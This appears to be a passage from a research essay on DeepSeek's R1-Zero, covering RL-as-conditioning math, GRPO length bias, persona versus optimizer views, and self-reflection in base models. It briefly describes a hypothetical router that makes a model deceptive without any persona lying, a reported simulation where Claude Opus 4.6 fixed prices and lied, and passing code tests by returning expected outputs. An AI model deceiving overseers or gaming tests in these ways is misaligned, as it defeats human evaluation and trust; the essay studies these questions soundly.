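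The other reason is that reusing a persona may be the simplest way to earn the reward. To predict people who pursue goals, a model must be able to work out how to reach a goal, and training can adapt that ability to new goals. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates. The argument is strongest when the trained behavior is something a human-like character could plausibly do. They think it might be weaker for models that handle data unlike anything people perceive, such as readings from industrial sensors, or that run hundreds of factories at once.

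R1-Zero's training fits the argument fairly well. People solve mathematics problems in writing, and the pretraining text contained a lot of this writing. The oddest thing about R1-Zero's situation was the length of its answers, which could run to 65,536 tokens by the end of training, about the length of a short novel. Few people have written out that much thought about one problem.

If personas do survive, the language model would be something like an operating system that runs characters as programs. Marks and colleagues place this picture at the opposite extreme from the masked shoggoth. The characters can have goals, but the model running them doesn't steer them toward goals of its own. In the strict version, a trained model still only predicts text, though the text it predicts has changed. The looser version allows small additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content whichever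 character is speaking, as long as all goal-directed behavior still comes from the characters. R1-Zero's habit of putting its reasoning between tags could be one such addition.

Studies of models' internal activity favor the looser version. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into simpler parts called features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. An autoencoder built for a base model usually works well, though not perfectly, on the chat model made from it, so most of the concepts seem to carry over. One comparison found that under 1% of features were specific to the trained model. Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may be better at finding reused features than new ones, which would make the base model's contribution look larger than it is.

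### Right answers as evidence

The strict version of the operating system picture follows from what Marks and colleagues call "fine-tuning = conditioning". Conditioning a probability distribution on a fact means discarding the cases that disagree with the fact and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. When a base model continues a text, it implicitly weighs hypotheses about who wrote it. On the conditioning view, training the model on a reply shifts probability toward the hypotheses that predicted that reply and away from those that predicted something else.

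A mathematical result about reinforcement learning supports part of this idea. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that maximizing reward under a KL penalty amounts to Bayesian inference, the standard method of revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The reference model supplies the starting probabilities, and the reward serves as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof, which runs as follows.

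Let π₀(x) be the probability of an answer x under the reference model, π(x) its probability under the model in training, and r(x) its reward. Training maximizes

J(π) = average of r(x) − β × average of log(π(x)/π₀(x))

where both averages are over answers that the model in training writes. The second average is the KL divergence of π from π₀. Now define a new distribution,

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

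where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z

Putting this into the first equation cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. The ideal result of training is therefore the reference model's distribution, with each answer reweighted by exp(r(x)/β).

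Suppose that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The reweighting then multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). With β = 0.5, that factor is exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that is right 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9, which become about 0.82 to 1, so its success rate rises to about 45%. Smaller values of β have a larger effect:

| β | Odds of a right answer multiplied by | Success rate starting from 10% | Success rate starting from 0.1% |
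|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.73% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 86% | 5.2% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.96% | 96% |

Every right answer's probability is multiplied by the same factor, so right answers keep their odds relative to one another. If the reference model wrote a correct algebraic solution three times as often as a correct geometric one, the ideal trained model would too. As β shrinks toward zero, the probability of a wrong answer also goes to zero, and the result approaches the reference model conditioned on being right. Sampling from the reference model until the checker accepts an answer would produce that limiting distribution without any training. Korbak and colleagues treat this kind of filtering as another way to do the same inference.

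The reweighting also makes writers who are often right more common, much as GRPO can favor a careful voice. Suppose a base model responds to a problem as a careful solver 10% of the time and is right in 70% of those responses. It responds as a hasty solver 60% of the time and is right in 5% of those, and the remaining 30% of its responses don't answer the question. Its overall success rate is 10%. With β = 0.5, the careful solver's share of all responses rises from 10% to 33%, and as β approaches zero it rises to 70%.

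This calculation treats each problem separately, so it doesn't explain why practice on one problem should help with another. The persona selection model would explain this. If one solver could have written the answers to many problems, a right answer to any of them is evidence for that solver on all of them. In the example, the careful solver is 14 times as likely as the hasty one to be right. By Bayes' rule, odds of 1 to 6 in favor of the careful solver become 14 to 6 after one right answer and about 33 to 1 after two.

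Korbak and colleagues don't show that training makes this second kind of inference, which is about authors across problems. Marks and colleagues think "fine-tuning = conditioning" is somewhat too strong, partly because some features appear only in fine-tuned models and partly because of how those models behave outside dialogue.

### Where R1-Zero departs from the ideal

R1-Zero's training differed from the ideal in several ways. *DeepSeek-R1* gives β as 0.001, which in the ideal case would multiply the odds of a right answer by exp(1,000), a number with 435 digits. The finished model would then solve practically every training problem that the base model had any realistic chance of solving. DeepSeek's method couldn't do that because it almost never sampled a right answer to the hardest problems. The equations describe where the reward was pushing R1-Zero, but training stopped well short of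 that point.

A small β also does less to preserve the base model's mix of right answers. By the last equation for J, moving away from the ideal distribution lowers J by β times the KL divergence. Suppose a model always gives the same right answer to a problem, while the ideal model would give it only once in a million tries. The divergence is the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8, so with β = 0.001 J falls by about 0.014 of a reward point, compared with a whole point for a wrong answer. In theory the penalty still favors the base model's usual ways of being right, but chance differences between samples could easily outweigh such a slight preference.

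Without a penalty, even that preference disappears. Korbak and colleagues show that a model trained on reward alone does best by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. If several outputs tie, it does equally well however it divides the probability among them. They call the result distribution collapse and cite cases from translation, summarization and story generation in which a model's writing became less fluent and less varied.

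The size of β may matter less than this suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. A short run of small updates can therefore keep a model near its starting point whatever β is. But R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and DeepSeek kept updating the reference model from which it measured that distance.

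DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps, which divided the run into 26 intervals. In the ideal case, this would not weaken the conditioning argument. Each interval would multiply the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β), so the whole run would multiply them by exp(26/β), as if DeepSeek had kept the original reference and used a β 26 times smaller. With β = 0.5, for example, two intervals would raise a success rate of 10% to 86%, the same as one interval with β = 0.25.

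Real training doesn't reach the ideal within an interval, and each new reference includes any other changes the model has undergone. If R1-Zero picked up an irrelevant habit by step 400, that habit became part of the new reference, and from then on the penalty discouraged R1-Zero from losing it. By the last interval, the starting distribution was R1-Zero at step 10,000, which may have been very different from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

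GRPO's rescaling of rewards is less of a problem for the simulacrum view. It gives some questions more weight than others, but if all the answers in a group format their tags correctly, every right answer in that group gets the same advantage.

Training departs from the ideal reweighting mainly because it works through samples and shared parameters. The ideal reweighting applies to every possible right answer, including those the model has never written. GRPO can reinforce only right answers among the 16 it samples, and it does so by adjusting parameters that also affect every other answer to every other question. Korbak and colleagues point out that a network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, in which case training can only approximate it. The result then depends on which changes are easiest for the network to make, which the equations don't determine. It favors the simulacrum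 view if the easiest change is to strengthen an existing writer, as Marks and colleagues would expect, and the optimizer view if building something new is easier.

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, which is some evidence that it isn't simply its base model conditioned on being right. Conditioning could lengthen the answers to hard problems if only long answers solve them, but if the base model often solved a problem briefly, most right answers to it would stay brief. Guo and colleagues report that length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. DeepSeek-V3-Base may occasionally have written correct solutions tens of thousands of tokens long, but probably not often enough for conditioning to explain all of the growth.

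The mathematics doesn't establish that R1-Zero is a reweighted version of its base model, but it does support the weaker claim that a reward for right answers doesn't favor strange ways of reaching them over familiar ones. Training began with the familiar ones, so a model that ended up reasoning in a way no human writer would must have done so because that way was right more often, or because of details of training such as sampling noise or the length of the run.

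Even an exact match with the ideal wouldn't fully settle the dispute. Korbak and colleagues base their derivation on a framework called control as inference, which treats decision-making in general as working out which actions are likely, given that they succeed. One can correctly describe a strong chess program in that framework as a random player conditioned on winning, but it would be odd to conclude that the random player could already play strong chess.

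Whether reward sharpened an existing ability or produced a new one depends on how much selection was needed. If a model is right with probability p, the KL divergence from its original distribution to the same distribution conditioned on being right is log(1/p). One bit is the selection needed to pick one of two equally likely options. A problem the model solves 10% of the time needs 3.3 bits, and one it solves once in a million tries needs about 20. In the first case, it is natural to say that the model could already play the successful solver. In the second, success comes almost entirely from the selection. DeepSeek-V3-Base already solved a fair share of competition problems, so many of the problems that R1-Zero learned to solve reliably were probably of the first kind. There could still be problems that the base model almost never solved, which the average wouldn't reveal, so researchers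 have compared base and reward-trained models by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k tries.

### A writer of worked solutions

DeepSeek concluded that pretrained checkpoints (the saved copies of a model from pretraining) already have the potential for complex reasoning, which is close to the simulacrum view. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly describes the training as giving the model the right incentives instead of teaching it how to solve problems.

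However, a base model can have the "potential" to reason well either because it already does so occasionally or because it learns to do so quickly. Only the first meaning supports the simulacrum view. DeepSeek's conclusion was not about characters, and it did not claim that the base model could already do everything R1-Zero could, since it also hoped that unrestricted reinforcement learning would produce new reasoning abilities.

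If R1-Zero is playing a character, it is most likely a writer of worked solutions. The pretraining text contained many such solutions, including those in textbooks and those posted online by people explaining their methods. The template called the writer "Assistant", a name already associated with the style of chatbot answers on web pages. But R1-Zero earned no reward for a greeting or an offer of further help, and it often earned reward by working through a problem. Training could therefore have made the character less like a chatbot and more like a textbook author while keeping the name "Assistant". R1-Zero's tendency to write "we", or to avoid the first person, fits this account, but it is weak evidence because "we" is the convention in mathematical writing and a base model might use it there whichever character it was playing.

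This writer needn't correspond to any real author. janus points out that most prompts describe situations that never occurred in the training text, and that a model handles them by combining things it learned separately. People who publish solutions usually leave out their dead ends, while people thinking aloud include them but may never reach an answer. A solver who thinks aloud at length and then gives a correct final answer could be a blend of the two. Shanahan and colleagues add that talking about simulacra doesn't require each character to be a distinct object inside the network, so the writer could be a collection of habits that tend to occur together.

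The writer would aim to solve the problem at hand, but that aim would end once the problem was solved. janus notes that simulated agents can vanish as soon as the scene changes and be replaced by others with different goals. A model playing a solver in one document could play a poet in the next and no longer pursue correct answers.

If "a writer of worked solutions" is defined so loosely that it means only whatever process produces right answers, the simulacrum view is almost impossible to distinguish from the modest optimizer view. A character has to include traits that the reward didn't select, just as a 19th-century map of the United States came with the archaic bird names. For a writer of worked solutions, these might include a textbook's way of addressing its readers, or the assumption that every question has a definite answer. Without some such traits, calling R1-Zero a simulacrum adds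 nothing to saying that it solves problems.

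## Views between the two, and what each view predicts

Accounts of R1-Zero other than the optimizer and simulacrum views are possible. Reward may have added something that pursues an aim without being a character, but is far simpler than a shoggoth. Or reward may have produced a character that no pretraining text contained. R1-Zero's training may also have been too narrow to show which account is right.

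### A router that chooses among personas

Marks and colleagues describe a "router" view, which lies between the shoggoth and operating system views. On this view, post-training builds a mechanism that selects which persona the model enacts. All the text still comes from personas learned in pretraining, but the pattern of selection can serve an aim that none of them has.

Their example is an assistant that a developer trains to keep users engaged. The model could learn to maintain several versions of the Assistant with different personalities and interests. It would keep estimating how likely the user is to be getting bored, and switch versions when the estimate was high enough. Each version might care only about its own favorite subjects, but users would still find the assistant hard to leave, because the switching amounts to a search for whichever personality holds their attention.

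A router could also make a model deceptive without any persona lying. Suppose a base model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so a researcher who examined each character for dishonesty would find none.

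Marks and colleagues put three limits on this mechanism. First, they imagine it as simple pattern-matching that chooses among superintelligent characters, so it is crude compared with the personas. Second, because it is crude, it may stop working in situations very unlike its training, so its aim is probably predictable from that training. Third, the model still writes as one of its personas at any given moment, so it can't drop them and act as something else.

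With these limits, the view is fairly easy to apply to R1-Zero, whose router would predictably aim for an answer that passes the check.

### A solver and a checker

A made-up example shows how outcome reward could build a router for mathematics. Suppose DeepSeek-V3-Base can write as a solver, who works toward an answer and stops, and as a checker, who looks for mistakes in the text so far. The solver is right half the time. The checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The router switches to the checker after each answer. It switches back to the solver if the checker rejects the answer and finishes if the checker accepts it.

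On each attempt, the chance of a right answer that the checker accepts is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The chance of a wrong answer that the checker accepts is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. In the remaining 40% of cases the solver tries again. If the attempts are independent and the model has room for as many as it needs, the share of final answers that are right is

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%

Checking multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio of the acceptance rate for right answers to the rate for wrong ones, which here is 0.9/0.3 = 3. It also makes responses longer, because the model averages about 1.7 attempts per question. A check that accepted only 10% of wrong answers would raise the success rate to 90%, with an average of two attempts. A check that accepted right and wrong answers equally often would make responses longer without improving accuracy.

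GRPO would reinforce the switching. Suppose 8 of 16 answers follow the rule, of which 6 are right, and the other 8 stop at the solver's first attempt, of which 4 are right. With 10 right answers in the group, each right answer has an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. The advantages total about +2.07 for the answers that follow the rule and −2.07 for the others. Training therefore makes switching more common, even if neither the solver nor the checker improves. The solver alone would stop at its first answer and the checker alone would never produce one, so only the rule keeps the model working until it has an answer that is likely to pass.

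Some evidence suggests that reasoning models write in several voices. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, compared a later release of R1 with DeepSeek-V3 on 8,262 problems. R1's reasoning more often contained shifts in perspective and questions followed by answers, even after they controlled for its greater length. DeepSeek had trained R1, but not R1-Zero, on reasoning in a conversational style, so this comparison is weak evidence about R1-Zero. Their other experiment is more relevant because they rewarded a small base model only for correct answers and correct format, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. The model's output became more conversational.

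However, a careful person also solves a problem and then checks the result, so a supporter of the simulacrum view can describe the solver and the checker as one character. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a model simulates a discussion directly or simulates a mind that imagines one. *DialogueReason* (2025), which trains models to reason in dialogue, suggests attributing the "Wait..." in ordinary reasoning to a "reflection agent". But naming the habit doesn't show that a separate character is speaking. Better evidence for a router would be voices that differ in traits unrelated to solving and checking, or switches that depend on something no character would care about.

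### A new character

Reward could also have produced a character that appears nowhere in the pretraining text but has traits as stable as a person's. Few people have written as much about one problem as R1-Zero sometimes did, so the pretraining text gave little indication of what such a writer would be like, and reward training had to determine the rest. Because the same parameters produce every answer, a habit that happened to accompany right answers in algebra could spread to geometry and programming. Kokotajlo's altered descendant of the Assistant would be a character of this kind. A new character would have some traits that don't raise the score, which the optimizer view does not predict, and people would not find the same combination of traits by sampling from the base model. Such a character differs from a simulacrum in degree, though, since janus allows simulacra that combine things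 a model learned separately.

### Whether R1-Zero is a fair test

All these accounts assume that R1-Zero's behavior can reveal what the reward produced, but it is doubtful that behavior can reveal lasting aims. Each training problem was a single question with a single answer, and R1-Zero couldn't look anything up, carry notes to the next question or see what happened after it answered. If agency involves preferences about future states, almost the only future state R1-Zero could affect was the rest of its own answer. A model that aimed only to solve the current problem would therefore have written much the same text as one with a lasting desire to be right.

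Other tasks give a model more opportunity to show an aim. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. R1-Zero's programming questions gave slightly more opportunity than its mathematics questions, because code can sometimes pass tests without solving the problem, for example by returning the expected outputs from a list. But *DeepSeek-R1* describes the test cases for the later model's competition programming questions as hidden. If R1-Zero's were hidden too, R1-Zero had little chance to cheat this way.

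Agency also has no agreed definition. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the concept may be unsuitable in ways that hide weaknesses in their analysis. For example, the solver-checker rule keeps the model working until a condition is met. That is enough for agency under a lenient definition, although a thermostat does the same, but it falls far short under a definition that requires preferences and foresight. Two people could therefore agree about everything R1-Zero does and still disagree about whether it is an optimizer.

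R1-Zero's reinforcement learning run was also small, at 101,000 H800 GPU hours. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, gives 2.788 million for DeepSeek-V3, including its chat training, so R1-Zero's run was about 3.6% as large. If agency without a persona develops only in much larger runs, its absence from R1-Zero would be weak evidence about models trained with far more reinforcement learning.

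This objection weakens negative results much more than positive ones. Suppose that a test on single problems would detect a lasting aim in 5% of models that have one and falsely report one in 1% of models that don't. A positive result would multiply the odds of a lasting aim by 5. A negative result would barely change them, multiplying them by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. So failing to find a lasting aim in R1-Zero would be poor evidence that it lacks one. The objection matters less for questions about where R1-Zero's abilities and habits came from, because researchers can compare it with its base model.

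### What to look for

The optimizer, simulacrum and router views differ on four testable points. The predictions below are inferences from the views, not forecasts by their supporters.

If reward built new machinery for self-reflection, DeepSeek-V3-Base should rarely or never question its own work. The simulacrum view requires the base model to do so at least sometimes, as some human writers do. The router view requires this too, because a model can't switch to a checker it can't already play, though reward could still have changed when the model switches.

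The simulacrum view also implies that the base model, given enough samples, should solve nearly everything R1-Zero can. The strong optimizer view implies that it would still fail on some problems. On the router view, the base model should catch up, but perhaps very slowly. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the solver gets each one right half the time. Alone, the solver gets all ten right about once in 1,024 tries. If the checker from the earlier example reviews every step, each step comes out right 75% of the time and the whole solution 5.6% of the time. The base model would need about 60 samples to have the same 5.6% chance of solving the problem at least once, and about 4,700 for a 99% chance. In a test that stopped at a few hundred samples, better switching could look like a new ability.

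R1-Zero may mix Chinese and English because mixing helps it reach right answers, because the base model already tended to write that way, or because the habit makes no difference to the answers and survived because the reward ignored it. The optimizer view best fits mixing that helps, but it also allows for habits that make no difference. *DeepSeek-R1* links the mixing to the base model's pretraining text, which was mostly in those two languages, and this fits the simulacrum view. A router could inherit both languages and learn to switch between them when it helps.

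Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether their account predicts anything about "neuralese", a private language that helps a model reason but that people can't follow. The reasoning should stay legible if a model treats its chain of thought as what the Assistant is thinking, but it might not if the model treats it as a calculation needed to simulate the Assistant. DeepSeek's template described the Assistant as reasoning "in the mind", so the simulacrum view gives some reason to expect legible reasoning from R1-Zero.

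Outside its training tasks, an optimizer might treat a request for a poem as another problem with a right answer, whatever voice it used. A simulacrum should show its character's other traits, or become a different character if the prompt calls for one. A router should always sound like some character, but it could switch at the wrong time, for example by stopping to check a poem for errors.

In the modest optimizer view, as in the simulacrum view, R1-Zero's abilities come from pretraining, so both views predict the same things about self-reflection and repeated sampling. Only R1-Zero's language and its behavior on other tasks could distinguish the two views. The table gives the strong optimizer view's predictions.

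| Question | Optimizer view | Simulacrum view | Router view | Views that predict the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does self-reflection predate the reward? | Rarely or not at all | Yes | Yes, though its timing may be new | Simulacrum and router |
| Can the base model match R1-Zero, given many samples? | Not on the hardest problems | Yes | Yes, but it may take thousands | Simulacrum and router |
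| Is the odd language useful, inherited or idle? | Useful or idle | Inherited | Inherited, with useful switches | Simulacrum and router if inherited; optimizer and router if useful |
| How does the model behave off its training tasks? | Treats requests as problems with right answers | Writes as a character with traits the reward didn't select | Writes as some character, but may switch at the wrong moments | Simulacrum and router, unless the switching misfires |

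## Whether the self-reflection came from the reward or from the base model

R1-Zero's tendency to stop and recheck its work is the best-known evidence that reward created something new. If reward did create this behavior, DeepSeek-V3-Base should rarely or never show it. DeepSeek presented the behavior as something that developed during training, and other researchers soon looked for it in base models.

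### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's example comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The task is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, isolates the remaining root and squares again, which gives

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

After some omitted lines, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It proposes to reevaluate the problem step by step, then copies out the original equation and squares both sides, as it did the first time. The excerpt in *DeepSeek-R1* ends with a suggestion to square both sides again.

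Reconsidering was a good idea at this point, because squaring an equation can introduce false solutions. To solve the problem, let y = √(a + x). Then y² = a + x and x² = a − y. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives y² − x² = x + y, or

(y − x)(y + x) = y + x

Since x equals a square root, it can't be negative, and y is positive. Dividing both sides by y + x therefore leaves y = x + 1. Substituting this into x² = a − y gives x² + x + 1 − a = 0, which has only one root that isn't negative:

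x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2

This is the only real solution, so it is also the sum. For example, when a = 3, x is 1, and √(3 − √4) is 1. The fourth-degree equation the model reached has three other roots, which for a = 3 are −2, about −1.30 and about 2.30. The four roots add up to 0 for any a, so a solver who forgot to test them would answer 0.

The excerpt doesn't show whether R1-Zero was about to make that mistake. DeepSeek left out the lines just before the interruption and cut the passage off before any answer, so readers can't tell whether reconsidering helped. The remark about flagging an aha moment adds nothing to the mathematics. The simulacrum view depends on R1-Zero having traits that the reward didn't select, and commenting on its own insights could be one of them. But this is a single passage that DeepSeek chose because it was interesting.

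### Counting reflective words

DeepSeek also measured the habit across training. Three experts suggested words that indicate reflection, and DeepSeek merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold, but the use of "wait" rose more abruptly. R1-Zero hardly used it early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* calls this sudden increase the "aha moment" and describes it as a distinct change in how the model reasoned.

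The fivefold to sevenfold rise is less impressive than it looks, because longer answers contain more of almost every word. Liu and colleagues gave the same 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base and the finished R1-Zero. Correct answers averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, and incorrect ones averaged 1,039 and 8,206, so both were about eight times as long. If DeepSeek counted words per answer, and the answers it counted grew by a similar factor, reflective words became slightly rarer relative to the rest of the text. This comparison is rough, since DeepSeek may have used other questions. "But" and "however" also appear in many sentences that involve no reconsideration.

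The rise of "wait" from almost nothing is harder to explain by longer answers, but it came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, at step 8,200. Starting over uses tokens, so the higher limit made it less risky. The limit could therefore explain the increase in "wait" as well as the jump in length and accuracy that DeepSeek attributes to it. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't separate the limit's effect from that of further training. The limit can't be the full explanation, though, because R1-Zero was already using "wait" occasionally thousands of steps earlier.

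### How the training formula can favor "wait"

The length bias in the common form of GRPO could also encourage reflection that doesn't help, because it penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less. Suppose half of the 16 answers to a question are right, so each wrong one has an advantage of −1. In one answer, the model has made an error it will never find. It will be wrong whether it stops at 1,000 tokens or writes "Wait" and continues to 10,000. Dividing by length gives the token that ends the short answer −0.001 and the "Wait" only −0.0001. The probabilities of the model's options at that point have to add up to 1, so penalizing stopping ten times as heavily makes "Wait" more likely.

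Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a fixed number instead of the answer's length, and it no longer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, this changes the advantages from ±1 to ±0.5. If the fixed number is 10,000, the two options compare as follows:

| Formula and outcome | Stops at 1,000 tokens | Writes "Wait", stops at 10,000 | Favored option |
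|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, wrong either way | −0.001 | −0.0001 | "Wait" |
| GRPO, right either way | +0.001 | +0.0001 | Stopping |
| Dr. GRPO, wrong either way | −0.00005 | −0.00005 | Neither |
| Dr. GRPO, right either way | +0.00005 | +0.00005 | Neither |

So the division encourages a model to keep going when it is failing and discourages it from double-checking when it is succeeding, which is nearly the opposite of useful reflection.

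When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, answers at first grew longer in both cases as the reward rose. After the reward leveled off, they kept growing only under ordinary GRPO. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems, with no loss of accuracy. Some of the added length in such runs therefore helps the model, and some is a by-product of the GRPO formula.

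It isn't clear that this happened to R1-Zero. The main formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a unit and doesn't divide by length. Models also write longer answers without that division. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied zero RL to ten base models, using a version of GRPO that gives every token in a group the same weight, and answers grew longer in nine of them.

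In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the division in the opposite way to what Liu and colleagues' analysis might suggest. They applied zero RL to a base model with a trillion parameters, first leaving out the division to encourage longer answers and later restoring it to stop them growing. The two accounts are compatible. Without the division, a right answer of 10,000 tokens has ten times as many rewarded tokens as one of 1,000, so it influences the model more. A long wrong answer also has more influence, but in the other direction, so whether answers get longer depends on how often the long ones are right.

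### Self-reflection before any reward

A few weeks after R1-Zero's release, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who later proposed Dr. GRPO, looked for self-reflection in base models that had received no reward training. For *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, a pilot study from Sea AI Lab, they gave 500 MATH questions to models from several families. They used either DeepSeek's template or one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, whichever suited the model. They sampled eight answers per question at each of ten temperatures, which control how random the choice of tokens is, for a total of 40,000 answers per model.

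They found phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again" in the output of Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math models, more often at high temperatures. Llama-3.1-8B produced none of the phrases they searched for. This may be partly because of the phrases they chose, since their later paper used a different list and found that Llama models often write "think again". The phrases used most differed between model families, and the team suspects this comes from their pretraining text.

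The pilot study didn't include DeepSeek-V3-Base, the one base model that could settle where R1-Zero's habit came from. Liu and colleagues tested it for the later paper, again on 500 MATH questions, using DeepSeek's template. They used two methods to detect reflection and counted a case only when both agreed, because each made mistakes alone. The first method searched for 15 words and phrases, such as "reconsider" and "double-check", and left out "wait" because it produced too many false positives. It still flagged an answer that only described a procedure, which was to increase a number and "check again". The second method used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether an answer revisited its steps or questioned its assumptions. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged an answer that only worked down through the multiples of 4 to find one divisible by 3.

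They report that DeepSeek-V3-Base produced "a decent amount" of self-reflection, but show the counts only in a chart. One of their examples, about the number of entries in Pascal's triangle, reads "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The formula that follows, (n + 1)!/(2!(n − 1)!), is correct for the first n rows. In another, about two dog walkers, the model finds that an equation has no valid solution and decides to check for an error. In a third, the model writes "Aha!" as it introduces a new idea, without correcting anything.

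These results count against the claim that reward created R1-Zero's self-reflection from nothing. The base model learned the habit before the reward was applied, whether people or chatbots wrote the text it learned from. The awkward silence is also the sort of detail one would expect from a model imitating a person, since a stage direction isn't needed for a calculation.

The counting method makes the base model and R1-Zero look more alike than they are. Liu and colleagues marked a question as showing reflection if any of its eight answers did. If a model reflects in 5% of its answers, and each answer is independent, it will reflect at least once on 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, of the questions. If it reflects in half its answers, the figure is 99.6%. A tenfold difference between two models would then appear as a threefold one. Liu and colleagues report that reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero,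 so reward quite possibly increased the habit a great deal.

### Whether reflecting goes with being right

A model can write "let me check" without checking anything. In the pilot study, Liu and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-Math-7B's reflections into four kinds. In the first, the model confirmed a right answer, and in the second, it corrected a wrong one. In the third, it introduced an error, such as replacing the correct x = 12 with x = 4. In the fourth, it reflected repeatedly without reaching an answer. They call the last two kinds superficial self-reflection.

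They also counted reflective phrases in the answers of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found most of them in wrong answers. They take this as a sign that base models tend to reflect superficially, but it is weak evidence. In their later paper, the model scored only 33% on 500 MATH problems with the same template. If about two-thirds of its answers are wrong, most of its reflection will be in wrong answers even if it reflects just as often when it is right.

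Liu and colleagues' test of R1-Zero was better because it compared answers to the same question. They took the MATH questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate than the others. The team concluded that self-reflection doesn't necessarily make R1-Zero's answers more accurate, though it might still have helped the model explore during training.

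It would be wrong to infer from this that the reflection was decoration. A person who rereads their work mainly when something looks wrong will have reread a lot of bad work. Suppose a model's first attempt at a question is right 60% of the time. It reflects after 10% of its right attempts and 60% of its wrong ones, and reflecting repairs half of the errors and does no harm. Out of 100 answers, this gives:

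| | Answers | Right in the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reflection | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Without reflection | 70 | 54 | 77% |
| All | 100 | 72 | 72% |

Reflection raises this model's accuracy from 60% to 72%, but answers with reflection are still less accurate than answers without it. A more direct test would be to interrupt R1-Zero just as it writes "Wait", force it to give its current answer, and compare that with the answer it gives when allowed to continue.

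### What a base model needs to begin with

If reward mostly amplifies reflection, its effect should depend on the base model. Zeng and colleagues trained their ten models on about 8,000 school and competition problems each, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They considered keywords a poor guide to reasoning, so they had GPT-4o label each answer for verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working) and two other habits. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

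| Base model | Accuracy before and after | Change in reflective habits |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% to 49.6% | Verification and backtracking from near 0% to about 50% of answers |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% to 29.2% | Verification up three- to fourfold from a low level |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% to 22.0% | Verification up three- to fourfold from a low level |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% to 55.2% | Little change from a high level |
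| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% to 61.9% | Little change from a high level |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3% to 18.6% | Low throughout |

The Qwen models improved by about 15 points without reflecting noticeably more, so outcome reward can raise accuracy substantially in other ways. Mistral-7B's answers also got longer, but Zeng and colleagues read them and found incoherent text in several languages.

Mistral-Small-24B is the best case for reward as the source of reflection, and Zeng and colleagues describe the habit as emerging from scratch. But a starting rate near 0% can still leave some examples to strengthen. They sampled eight answers per question, so one pass through 8,000 questions produces 64,000 answers. If one answer in a thousand contained a check, training would have 64 of them to strengthen. Raising the rate from one in a thousand to one in two would multiply the odds by about 1,000, which is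 about ten doublings. Whether to call that creating a habit or amplifying one is partly a matter of words, but the training method needs some answers that already contain checks.

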